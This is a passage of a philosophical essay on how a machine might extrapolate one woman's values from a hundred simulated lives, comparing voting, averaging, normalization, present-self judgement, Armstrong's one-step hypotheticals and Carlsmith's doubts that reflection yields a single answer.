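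Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value the police job at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation job is worth 5 whatever α is. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

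The result therefore depends on the weights, α. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices the person now benefits from. But Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that these are suggestions about what is reasonable. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Fernando, one of Pettigrew's characters, can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows he will resent it once he retires. He can't use the theory to decide whether to commit until he has decided how much weight to give his retired self.

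For Ana, the simplest choice is to weight all the runs equally. Family then averages 4.75, craft 5.9 and public service 3.9. Craft wins with only 35 first choices because the family Anas also score it fairly high. It also beats the teaching job, which averages just under 5.5, even though the public-service Anas score craft at 0 and every group prefers the teaching job to the lottery. Newberry and Ord complain that averaging tends to choose extreme options over compromises in this way. A defender of averages can answer that the craft Anas gain more from craft than the others lose, but that comparison makes sense only if a score of 10 means the same for every Ana.

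The scores of different Anas may not be comparable. Suppose the public-service Anas feel everything ten times as strongly, so that their scores should be 100, 30 and 0. Public service then averages 26.4, family 11.5 and craft still 5.9. Much smaller differences would also change the result. Public service wins if its supporters' scores count for more than 1.8 times as much as they do in the table, and family wins if the family Anas' scores count for just over 1.7 times as much instead. So a mistake of less than a factor of two about how strongly different Anas feel could change the machine's advice.

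### One scale for a hundred Anas

Gambles show how much a family Ana likes craft compared with family, but not whether she cares more than another Ana does. If we multiplied all her scores by ten, she would still accept and refuse the same gambles. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser note, economists have long had this trouble comparing different people, and it arises again between versions of one person.

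The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy. If Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well, she can ask herself whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and her answers put both friends on one scale. Pettigrew doubts that this works in the cases that matter most. A man without children would have to judge whether losing his job now is worse than being a father whose child has lost a job, and Paul's argument about parenthood suggests that he can't.

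Normalization sets everyone's scale by a rule, so it doesn't require empathy. Under the zero-one rule, each person's worst outcome counts as 0 and her best as 1. Ana's table already follows this rule for its three options, except that its scale runs to 10. If the public-service Anas submit scores of 100, 30 and 0, the rule turns them back into 10, 3 and 0, and craft wins again.

This protects against a few extreme runs. Suppose one Ana in the hundred has a religious conversion and scores life in a closed convent at 1,000, while the other 99 score it at 0. The convent averages 10 and beats craft. Newberry and Ord call this problem *fanaticism*, because a view with very little support can determine the result if it assigns enormous stakes to the choice. If we normalize the convert's scores so that her best outcome counts as 10, the convent averages 0.1. A parliament limits her in a similar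 way, since she has one seat however strongly she feels.

But normalization leaves open whether the public-service Anas really cared ten times as much. If years of looking after sick people had made them feel everything more intensely, normalization would erase that difference.

The zero-one rule also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and is scored 0. This raises the scores of other outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream, even though imagining torture has not made them any better for him.

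The same thing happens to Ana if we put status back on the list. Suppose the craft Anas loathe status so much that it would score −40 on their old scale, while the other Anas put it just below their third choice. When we stretch the craft Anas' scale to include status, their score for family rises from 0 to 8. Family's average rises from 4.75 to 7.55 and overtakes craft, which stays at 5.9, even though no Ana has changed her mind about family or craft and none of them wants status.

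Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize by variance, which sets each person's scale by the spread of all her scores, not just the two extremes. The winner here is the same, since family still overtakes craft when status is on the list.

Pettigrew instead looks for something that two selves value equally, adapting a proposal that Jacob Ross made for comparing moral theories. Aneri's change of career presumably doesn't affect how much she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream, so the values she gives them might serve as fixed points, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. But a full description of any outcome in which she eats ice cream also includes her job, and the value of the job has changed.

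So he asks her to compare differences in how much she likes outcomes. In one complete outcome, Aneri is an officer and eats chocolate ice cream. In another, everything is the same except that the ice cream is vanilla. She might judge that her liking for the first has grown by as much as the difference between her old self's liking for the two. Two judgements of this sort are enough to put the desires of her old and new selves on the same scale, and she doesn't need to know how strong any desire is in absolute terms.

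This method might suit branches. A craft Ana and a family Ana both remember being Ana at 30, though neither remembers being the other. A craft Ana could say that a certain life in the workshop matters more to her now than it did at 30, and that the increase is about equal to how much she would have minded, at 30, losing a room of her own. If a family Ana made similar comparisons, the machine could express both sets of scores on the 30-year-old's scale. Two strangers have no such common starting point. But the method relies on each Ana accurately remembering how strongly she felt twenty years ago. The machine has a model of Ana at 30, so it can measure how much she minds a loss, but it can't easily check an older Ana's claim that her feelings have since grown by the same amount.

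### Lives that the voters have not lived

crazy88 and Muehlhauser admit that no member of their parliament could compare her life with all the others, because none would have had all the experience required. Her scores for the other lives might simply be wrong. They reply that their method can tolerate some error, as long as it leads somewhere nice to live.

In Ana's case it may not be accurate enough. Suppose each Ana has spent most of her twenty years on whatever she ranks first. Then only the three 10s in the table are based on experience, and the other scores are largely guesses. Craft wins because the family Anas score it at 6. If they had lived a life of craft and found it worth only 3, craft would average 4.7 and family would win with 4.75. More runs wouldn't correct the error if most family Anas make the same mistake.

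One could refuse to count the guesses. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do. Pettigrew's theory is partly similar, because only the selves who exist in an outcome contribute to its value. The Aneri who goes into conservation therefore contributes nothing to the value of a life in the police.

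Counting only first-hand scores would remove the guesses, but it would leave a three-way tie. The family Anas give family 10, the craft Anas give craft 10, and the public-service Anas give public service 10, because we set everyone's favourite at 10.

Where each person sets the zero on her scale now matters too, as Pettigrew shows for his own theory. As long as the same 100 Anas score every option, adding five points to all the craft Anas' scores raises every option's average equally, so the comparison between options doesn't change. But if only craft Anas judge the life of craft, the extra five points raise only craft's average. So a designer who tries to avoid relying on guesses needs a common scale even more.

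### Damaged delegates and selfish ones

crazy88 and Muehlhauser also worry about who gets a seat. If most of the lives a person could live would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Giving each Ana one seat protects the others from a few damaged runs, but not from 60 of them.

We could exclude damaged selves from the parliament, but it isn't always clear who should count as damaged. An Ana who can no longer follow a question is easy enough to rule out, while the mother in the neonatal ward is a harder case, because she became depressed but may also have learned something there. If we exclude her, we lose the kind of experience we ran the simulation to collect. The parliament can't decide such cases itself, since we would first have to settle who votes on them.

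A commenter on the post doubted that even healthy delegates would act in the original person's interest. They might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or each might argue for the life that would make the original most like that delegate. They might also decide that the original is a different person from them and make her life as amusing as possible.

This is a good reason not to have simulated people do the bargaining. The machine could record each Ana's answers at the end of her run and have a program bargain from those answers. It should also put the question in Railton's form, asking each Ana what she would want for Ana at 30 rather than for herself. A craft Ana may love her work but remember how long she was poor, and think that a woman of 30 with a baby should do something else. The scores might then be quite different.

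### Between people and within one person

Another commenter asked why anyone should accept a parliament within one person when people don't accept a parliament as the final answer to conflicts of value between them. crazy88 and Muehlhauser had partly answered this in the post by saying they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had decided. That is plausible, since most people would want to know that 40 of their possible selves put family first. But they could find this useful without thinking that the vote should settle anything.

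The comparison with citizens is imperfect because Ana's branches don't have to live under one another's rules. Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances partly because they stop a majority from always getting its way, but it is hard to see what fairness to the craft Anas would require.

The comparison with moral uncertainty also has a gap. Kira's 40 per cent is her probability that a moral theory is true, which is a good reason to give that theory 40 per cent of the seats. The 40 in Ana's table is an estimate of how often she would come to put family first under the conditions the designers chose. It would be the probability that family is best for her only if there were a fact about what is best for her and each run were an equally reliable attempt to find it. If easy births tend to produce Anas who put family first, designers who simulated more easy births would give family more seats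 without having learned anything about what is good for her.

### Whether any version wants the average

The averages rank craft first, family second and public service third. Not one of the 100 Anas has this ranking.

Pettigrew accepts that a combined view will typically differ from every member's own. He argues that it should at least be no further from their views than necessary, which he calls the principle of minimal mutilation. Suppose Omar, Pepijn and Quentin score an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3. If we gave the group a combined score of 1, we could move closer to all three by raising it to 3. Pettigrew extends this to many options by treating each person's scores as a point in space and measuring straight-line distances. If a combined set of scores is not a weighted average of the members' scores, some other set is closer to every member, whereas any change to a weighted average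 takes it further from at least one of them.

This is a good argument for averaging once the scores are on a common scale, but it doesn't favour any particular set of weights. A weighted average that gives the craft Anas all the weight and the others none passes the test as well as one with equal weights.

The fact that no Ana holds the combined ranking is not a serious objection in itself. If one person wants the heating at 18 degrees and another wants it at 22, they may sensibly settle on 20, which neither wanted. It matters more whether Ana will be glad of the life that results, because she has to live it. We can learn something from the 100 runs about a life devoted to craft, since 35 Anas came to put craft first. We can learn much less from them about a life with 40 per cent of her time for family, 35 per cent for craft and 25 per cent for public service, because perhaps no Ana lived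 that way. The machine should run her through that life too before recommending it.

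## The view that present values should judge the branches

Voting and averaging count every simulated Ana's wishes, but another view uses the simulated Anas only as sources of information. The runs show what might happen to Ana and what she might come to care about, and the response to them should depend on her values at 30, including her wishes about how to change. Bykvist asks whether someone thinking about parenthood should consult her present, career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become. On this view, she should consult her present self, after learning as much as she can about the other.

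This would avoid two earlier problems. The 100 Anas could disagree without preventing an answer, because none of them would be the judge. The machine also wouldn't need to put their feelings on a common scale, because it would use only the scale Ana has at 30.

### The heroin reply

Sobel argued that people can't evaluate some lives without living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In a comment under the post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky replied that he doubted the judgement you would make after leading a life is always correct. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this predictable opinion as a reason to give him any. He thinks the AI should work out how his current values judge the experiences ahead of him. It should not have what he calls "direct empathy" with his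 future selves, which would turn each of their cravings into an equally strong reason.

A person's present values can take later wishes into account, because they include how the person now feels about having new desires fulfilled. Suppose Ana at 30 scores a life of craft at 10, family at 7 and public service at 0, and adds 5 points to whichever she would later want most. If she came to want family most, it would score 12 and craft 10, so her present values would also favour family. If she came to want public service most, it would score only 5, and her present values would still favour craft. With a bonus of more than 10 points, her present values would favour whichever of the three she later wanted most. A life on heroin might start at −100, and no bonus she is likely to give would raise it above the others.

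Sobel also worried that an idealized self might find the actual person's life so poor that the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky traces this judgment to the habit of measuring gains and losses from one's own position, since people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. He would convert such feelings into scores for outcomes and give the judge an accurate model of how the original person would react to each. The simulated Anas probably have the same habit. A family Ana who considers a life without children imagines losing Mateo. Ana at 30 doesn't have Mateo, but she does have a workshop she could lose, so her position isn't neutral either.

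Yudkowsky admits that his reply mostly relocates Sobel's problem, since someone still has to specify a judge who cares about future selves without taking on their impulses. One reader suggested fixing the criteria in advance, for example as a weighted average of longevity, happiness, having children and influence on the world. The machine would score each simulated life, and the person would choose an acceptable one from the top ten. Another reader objected that anyone with such a formula would not need extrapolation. But Ana might recognise a life she liked among the ten even if she could not write a formula to pick it out.

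### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong is wary of long simulations. He wants to combine one person's preferences into a single utility function and to collect them with very short prompts, which he describes in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, makes a person picture two situations and prefer one of them. She doesn't have to answer. Each prompt produces a mental model and a judgement, J, within that model. If S is keeping the workshop and S′ is giving it up, J(S, S′) might be positive when she prefers S, and its size shows how strongly. J(S′, S) is the same number with the opposite sign. J is undefined for situations she isn't comparing.

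The machine estimates how she would react to every such prompt over perhaps a week, assuming each time that it is her first prompt of the week. Ten thousand questions would therefore all go to the same Ana, and no answer would affect the next. This is meant to stop the machine from changing her values instead of finding out what they are. The questions can still be new to her. Armstrong would ask, for example, whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He calls this a minimum extrapolation and the first tentative step of CEV.

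People may reason at length about a short question. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of ten firefighters who could save a relic from the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. One person might answer immediately that no object is worth a life. Another might consider the relic's history, the millions who would enjoy it and the firefighters' ages, treat the risk as roughly equivalent to one certain death, and narrowly decide against the rescue. Armstrong counts the second answer as a collection of preferences joined by reasoning, so the machine should record each part separately.

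Even short questions can get varied answers from the same person. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone what he would pay for a small violin. His answers vary widely around an average of about 5.5, but they follow a pattern. They depend on whether he is asked in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and on whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. The machine could take the average, or it could ask whether he would rather trust his morning self and whether his liking for handmade things is genuine. Without a good model of his brain, it could ask only one or two questions before his attitude to the violin changed. A reader asked why Armstrong regards the later answers as the tainted ones, since we usually expect people's opinions to improve when they think for longer.

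Armstrong also explains why he hesitates to rely on what a person would want in a very different life. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes a well-off person who says he would save if he were poor, but who would in fact spend. His preference once poor might depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had made him so, and an AI that chose how he became poor would also be choosing his preference. But his present preference rests on a wrong idea of how he would feel. Armstrong doesn't decide between the two, and hopes the method will reach an acceptable result whichever it favours.

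Ana's three groups also result from different routes, and none of them shows what she "would want as a mother". A machine using one-step hypotheticals could describe a run to her in a minute. It might tell her that she sold her tools at 34 and hardly thought of them again, then record whether she was relieved or appalled. It would repeat this with other wordings, because she may react differently to "sold" than to "gave up". The drawback of this caution is that Ana reacts to a one-minute summary of twenty years and loses most of what they would have taught her.

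### Advice that someone could justify to her

Shemmer argues that Railton's theory doesn't say by what standard the fully informed self should choose what to want for the actual person. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that this would be good for the neighbour. An informed self might similarly want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart. We can't solve this by requiring him to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is supposed to define.

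Shemmer's solution is to require advice that the actual person could reasonably accept. She need not follow the reasoning herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must in principle be able to see the justification. A man about to drink petrol he thinks is gin could accept a warning, because he could have the liquid tested and he doesn't want to die. But suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused that preference without giving the man any reason to share it, since vanilla isn't a means to anything he already wants. Even if the adviser reports that mango produces a delight the man has felt before and wants again, Shemmer thinks nobody could check that the two delights feel the same. The adviser's tastes may also keep changing as he goes on living, in which case advice based on them would never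 settle.

That leaves advice based on the person's own goals and on facts that others could check. A craft Ana could advise her to sign the lease now because rents on the street are about to double. A public-service Ana could tell her which hospital charity wastes its volunteers' time. But none of the three groups could justify its ranking to her. A family Ana who says "you'll see when the baby comes" is not giving advice in Shemmer's sense, even if all 100 say it. This version protects Ana from being persuaded by people she has no reason to believe, but it discards the values she could learn only from experience, which were the main reason for simulating her life.

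Shemmer thinks this result clashes with our ordinary beliefs about well-being. He describes going to a James Bond film in the mood for action, then realizing as he watches that he wants something subtler. A drama would have been better for him, but nothing he could have known beforehand would have justified telling him so. In a harsher example, a man hates gay people, but his informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay person and now wants to move to San Francisco. The actual man would conclude that the isolation had driven his informed self mad. Most of us think the actual man would be better off if he changed. Shemmer leaves open whether to give up the theory or the intuition.

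People who use extrapolation as a method can avoid part of this problem. Shemmer can't appeal to the man's wish for an enjoyable evening, because a theory that defines well-being would be circular if it assumed that enjoyment was good for him. A machine used to find out what Ana values can take such wishes into account. If she already wants to enjoy her evenings, simulating a hundred of them is a good way to choose a film. It is less clear that she should choose a life this way, because a life on heroin could also be enjoyable.

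### Whether the present self can judge

All these versions rely on the judgement of a woman who has not had the experience. Paul argues that it would not be rational for Ana to choose either motherhood or childlessness because of what she imagines motherhood would be like. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) opens with an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. His minions think the choice is easy, and a friend who was unsure at first has already accepted. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because people who had become vampires might praise the life whether or not it had been a good choice for them. Yudkowsky's addicted self raises the same difficulty, but Yudkowsky already has an opinion of heroin.

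Ana could still estimate the value of motherhood, as Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). The machine could help by predicting her health, her friendships and how she would spend her days, all of which she can evaluate at 30. But some of that value may lie in how motherhood feels, and she would have to rely on the simulated mothers to know that. Their values would then influence the judgement after all. A defender of the view can accept this as long as Ana decides whom to believe. She might trust a mother about how it feels to hold her child and still distrust an addict about whether to take heroin. But she would need some account of which experiences distort judgement.

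Paul suggests that a person can choose an experience in order to discover what it is like, which she calls revelation. Ana could want this at 30, and all 100 runs would satisfy the wish, so it could be a reason to choose motherhood without being a reason to prefer any branch. *Choosing to be changed* objects that revelation, taken alone, ignores a person's practical identity and her moral reasons. This seems right, because Ana may have commitments that make her who she is, and the child's interests matter as well as her curiosity. Curiosity would also be a reason to try heroin, unless other present values overruled it.

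### Many small steps

One short step can't take Ana very far. She could go further by taking several, each approved by the self before it, but Armstrong describes how such a series might lead him to values he now rejects. He wants to be more altruistic, so he becomes a perfect altruist towards humans and starts to care more about animals. His later selves extend their concern to all sentient creatures equally, then to all living things, and finally to everything that exists. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis. The first Armstrong doesn't accept these values just because they developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. He wants to change the path now that he knows where it leads.

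He explains the problem in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*. If an extrapolation stops when the person no longer wants to change, only the end point is tested, and it can be any distance from the start. He proposes penalising distance from the original values. One measure proposed in the discussion is how much worse the outcome would be, judged by the original values, if someone with the new values took control. By Ana's own scores at 30, without the bonus, the loss would be zero if a craft Ana took control, 3 points if a family Ana did and 10 if a public-service Ana did. This measure doesn't require comparing feelings between Anas, but it favours the later self who most resembles her, even if that self learned least.

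A reader proposed limiting the chain to two or three steps, which would leave some room for growth. This would limit how far Ana could drift, but the result would still depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that at 30 she would welcome both caring more about children and having higher standards in her joinery. If she came to care more about children first, she would no longer want standards that take up her evenings, and if she adopted the standards first, she would no longer want to care so much about anything else. She would end up with whichever change came first, though she initially approved of both. Three such changes could come in six orders. Armstrong's original method avoids this problem by putting every question to the same unchanged Ana, so it works only while she isn't allowed to learn from her answers.

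Real life is also a chain of changing values. If the machine keeps using Ana's values at 30, a public-service Ana of 50 will have to live by preferences she has outgrown, and Armstrong expects people in this position to rail against their past selves. If it consults her new values each year, Ana at 30 controls only the first step.

### Conflicting wishes about how to change

Ana at 30 may not have a single opinion about how she should change. She might want parenthood to change her deeply, and also want to remain someone who finishes what she starts. Yudkowsky would call this "muddle". In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong points out that many such wishes are conditional. A person may want to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but want to abandon it if most of her friends do. Her wishes about who to become then depend on whom she meets, which is one reason the runs diverged.

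She may also be wrong about her future wishes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and believes she will want apples tomorrow, when she will actually want oranges. Armstrong concedes that this is a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to study people over time. In theory, a present wish to follow her different tastes at different times would solve it. This works well for fruit but less well for Ana's rankings, because a general wish to follow her later tastes would bring back all three groups with equal authority.

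Defenders can reply that a few conflicting wishes in one woman are easier to handle than 100 conflicting lives. She could sleep on the question, or talk to someone who knows her well. If she remains undecided, the machine can leave the choice to her, as it would under the agreement rule.

### Endorsing a kind of change in advance

The most serious problem with the view is that it can protect a person's present faults. A reader of Armstrong's story considered a rule that would block any change whose eventual consequences the person now finds unpalatable. Under that rule, a committed racist would never accept a version of himself that had lost his racism. Another reader compared Armstrong to children who learn that they will one day care more about work than play and look for a way to prevent it.

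However, a person can welcome a kind of change without knowing its result. For example, she might say now that she would accept a philosophical position if she heard a very convincing argument for it, without saying which one. Similarly, Ana could want to care more about whatever she came to understand better, and reject changes caused by exhaustion or a partner's bullying. The machine would then judge each run by how she reached her values, and a family Ana could pass even if her ranking surprised the Ana of 30.

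Armstrong's seven selves show why this may not be enough, since he approved of the kind of change at every step. He therefore also wants a good end result to seem at least acceptable to the present self, perhaps with some oddities. The present self needn't want that result, but the racist could still reject it as unacceptable. One reader suggested letting the first and last selves argue, and accepting the later values if the first self was convinced. Another asked how the machine would distinguish argument from hypnosis. Shemmer's trusted third person might help by checking an argument too long or too unfamiliar for the first self to follow, but this wouldn't help a racist who trusts only other racists.

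Even if this works, it may leave Ana with several acceptable futures. Suppose 30 of the family Anas, 25 of the craft Anas and 20 of the public-service Anas reached their values in ways she endorses. The machine has discarded a quarter of the runs, but all three rankings remain, and majority votes among the other 75 Anas would still form a cycle. If the machine then asks the 30-year-old Ana which of them she would rather become, she will probably choose one who puts craft first, as she might have done before the machine ran anything.

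## The view that divergence leaves no single answer to find

Ana's own standards at 30 can fail to rule out any of the three rankings, and the results of voting and averaging depended on the designer's choices. Perhaps nothing about Ana settles which ranking she would really hold on reflection. If so, there is no such ranking for a better method to find.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for something like this in a 2021 essay. He was arguing against the theory that a thing is valuable for you because some idealized version of you would value it, which he had treated as roughly his own best guess. Applied to Ana, the argument goes as follows.

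1. Ana has no fixed store of values that a machine could hold constant while it gave her more knowledge and experience.
2. So the machine can't check its result against what she valued all along. The procedure it uses helps to settle what counts as her values.
3. Reasonable procedures may give different results, for example when the same experiences come in a different order.
4. Facts about the world don't single out one procedure as the right one.
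5. Ana's actual attitudes don't single one out either, because they conflict, and because she might be wrong about which procedure to trust.
6. The attitudes she would have after idealization can't do it, because we would already need a procedure to find out what they are.
7. So unless the procedures happen to agree, there is no single set of values that Ana would have on reflection.

### Nothing to hold constant

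Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its code. An engineer could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the slot to confirm that the goal had not changed. Nobody would need to extrapolate Clippy's values, since anyone could read the slot. People have a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings, which extrapolation is supposed to turn into something as definite as Clippy's goal.

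This is a problem even for those who use extrapolation only as a method. crazy88 and Muehlhauser said that their parliament could tolerate some error. But error is measured against a right answer, so if there is no right answer about Ana, nobody can measure the parliament's error.

Giving a person all the facts may not lead to a single answer, partly because she has to learn them in some order. In ordinary life, Carlsmith says, you might meet someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and fall in with libertarians. He suspects that idealized lives could depend just as much on chance. Facts also may not settle what to want for its own sake. If Ana can't work out how to weigh family against craft from everything she knows now, knowing more may not help. This part of the argument relies on David Hume's view of facts and values,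 and someone who thinks that experience reveals what is valuable will reject it.

A person who knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of tiny mirror-like machines bouncing light in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain the attraction, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather have a field of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, but it is hard to see what would make that claim true or false.

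Any fuller procedure requires someone to make more decisions, such as how much a simple principle should count against a strong feeling. In physics, simple theories have often turned out to be right, but Ana has no record of right answers about her own values.

We could leave these decisions to Ana, as people who let present values judge the branches would do. Carlsmith objects that she may be torn about procedures as well as about lives, and that her choice of procedure might depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. He also finds it unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule all her other opinions. Suppose she trusts a procedure in which she talks everything over for years with a wise friend, and then learns that she would come out of it indifferent to craft. She could give up the procedure just as reasonably as she could give up craft.

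### Procedures that approve of themselves

Perhaps the right procedure is one that Ana would still choose after going through it. Carlsmith calls such a procedure self-ratifying, and he thinks the test is far too easy to pass. A family Ana believes that motherhood showed her what matters, so she approves of a procedure that included it. A craft Ana approves of hers for a similar reason. Someone who brainwashed Joe into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". The same goes for gentler influences, such as a novel that turns its readers into egoists.

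*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging how AI systems change people's preferences, includes a test with this weakness. The test assesses the whole course of a person's changing preferences by how much her preferences at the final time, T, support it. The paper acknowledges that the verdict depends on which T we pick. If we set T at the end of Ana's twenty years, all 100 courses could score well, each by the standards it had produced.

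The test can still find failures. In the 15 runs where Ana gave up her lease and bitterly regretted it, what happened was bad even by the values she ended up with. So a person's later rejection of a procedure counts against it, although a procedure she approves of may be no better than many others.

Adding more checks doesn't help much. Suppose we define what is valuable for Joe as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies, thinking for just as long, would have approved each step. We could just as well require a hundred copies or a billion years, and the second ten copies might need checking too. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number, because any procedure he specifies might contain a mistake that a longer one would reveal.

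People who run real computers can ignore this because they only need a procedure that does better than the alternatives, and they can stop when further reflection isn't worth the electricity. But according to the theory Carlsmith is attacking, the result of the procedure *makes* something valuable for Joe. If a thousand years of reflection gives one result and two thousand gives another, defenders of the theory need a reason to prefer one of them, and the cost of electricity can't determine what is valuable for Joe.

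### Advisors and self-creation

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are "candidate advisors". Joe can listen to them as much or as little as he likes, but none of them has the final say about what is valuable for him.

He illustrates this with a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. At first the ghost is not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it a good deal because it sees what he overlooks. Then he lets it copy itself, bring in other people, experiment on its own mind and found a civilization, which reports to him on what it values. If that report *defined* what was valuable for him, all the earlier problems would return, since a slightly different ghost might have founded a very different civilization. If the ghosts are only advisors, he can follow them closely in the early years and less closely as they become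 harder to understand. Eventually he would have to decide whether they have gone wrong, because there may be no answer left to discover.

This is what he means by saying that a person must "actively create" herself. Suppose Ana already knows every fact and believes that she should do whatever she would do if she knew every fact. When she asks what she would do, she finds that she would try to do what she should do. She will keep going round in this circle until she makes a choice.

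An obvious worry is that a choice not held to any standard is arbitrary, like taking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply, but he points out that people don't care which tin they get, whereas Ana would care very much which life she got.

Carlsmith also goes further than the argument from divergence supports. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. That is plausible for Voldemort. But if all 100 Anas reported that a life of status had made them miserable, and Ana at 30 wanted to be happy, ignoring them would be a mistake about how to get what she already wants. Carlsmith accepts that people can make such mistakes. So the claim that Ana is free to create herself is most convincing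 where her advisors disagree about ends.

### Not knowing, several answers, and no answer

When runs diverge, people tend to say that "there is no right answer", but this can mean several things.

There may be a right answer that we don't know. If so, one ranking really is Ana's, and at least 60 of the 100 runs produced the wrong one. The runs are like bathroom scales that disagree about a person's weight. It would make sense to look for what caused the errors, and perhaps to favor the ranking that most of the reliable runs support.

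There may be several equally good answers. Family, craft and public service would then all be correct choices for Ana. Picking one of the three at random would be harmless, though choosing status would still be a mistake.

Or there may be no answer, because nothing about Ana makes family better for her than craft, worse, or exactly as good. One way to tell this from a tie is to improve one option slightly, which would break a tie. If two roads are equally long, for example, shortening one by ten metres makes it the better route. But a slightly bigger workshop probably wouldn't settle whether Ana should put craft above her family, which suggests that the two lives aren't tied, at least by her present standards.

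The table of Ana's runs looks the same on all three readings, so we can't tell from the divergence alone which is true, but its causes give some evidence. If most of the Anas who put craft first did so because they wrongly believed that their children were happier in nursery, the problem is ignorance, and correcting the belief might change their ranking. If Anas who have the same information and have made no mistakes that anyone can find still disagree, ignorance becomes a worse explanation.

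In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series on moral anti-realism, Lukas Gloor calls a person's values *under-defined* if no account of them is uniquely correct, even given everything there is to know about her. The term covers both of the remaining readings. Gloor treats confident but very different results from different runs of reflection as a sign of under-definedness, which he says comes in degrees and need not be a problem. Ana's values could be fully definite about cruelty and under-defined about whether to spend Sundays in the workshop.

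### Whether more reflection would bring the branches together

Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if the procedures give different answers, and he allows that they might agree. Perhaps Ana would reach the same values after enough reflection, whatever she learned first. He regards this as an empirical question, and he guesses that the outcome is fairly sensitive to where and how a person starts.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes a more detailed case for doubting that people in general would come to share one moral view under good conditions. They expect advanced AI to remove many factual and logical mistakes, and they even imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But they don't think this would be enough for agreement. Two people who start in the same spot and walk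 ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Similarly, people today may agree as much as they do partly because none of them has taken their moral reflection very far.

They also argue that ethics has many "free parameters", or questions that good reasoning leaves open. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how to resolve inconsistencies, how much to trust first intuitions, and how far to move from one's starting point. A supposedly correct setting for these would not help someone who thinks that values depend on the person, because she could ask why she should use it instead of the one she prefers.

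The essay is mostly about different people, but Ana's runs have more in common than any two strangers do. They share a childhood, a temperament and her habits of thought at 30, which ought to fix some of the parameters. But a shared start may not be enough, since the two walkers also began in the same spot. Motherhood may also change how Ana thinks, as well as what she wants. An Ana who has learned on the ward to distrust tidy principles will settle her inconsistencies differently from one who has not.

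A computer model gives some support to the idea that a shared start is not enough to ensure a shared conclusion. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate agents who adjust a general principle and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Suppose Tweedledum and Tweedledee hold the same principle, have considered the same cases, and meet a new case where the principle conflicts with their intuition. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both are using the method correctly, but they may reach different conclusions. They could also have put the case aside, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit the principle.

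Every agent in the simulations reaches an equilibrium, but it is surprisingly hard to get them all to the same few. Agents can diverge even when they share intuitions, initial principles and ways of revising them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose their simplifications to make agreement easier, so they expect real reflection to produce no more agreement. Still, the model reduces each case to a string of yes-or-no features, which is far simpler than a real case such as a premature birth, and we can't infer from the result how far Ana in particular would drift. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people in real communities reach agreement largely by talking to one another. The simulated Anas in different runs can't do this, and if the designers let them, their agreement might only reflect which Ana was most persuasive.

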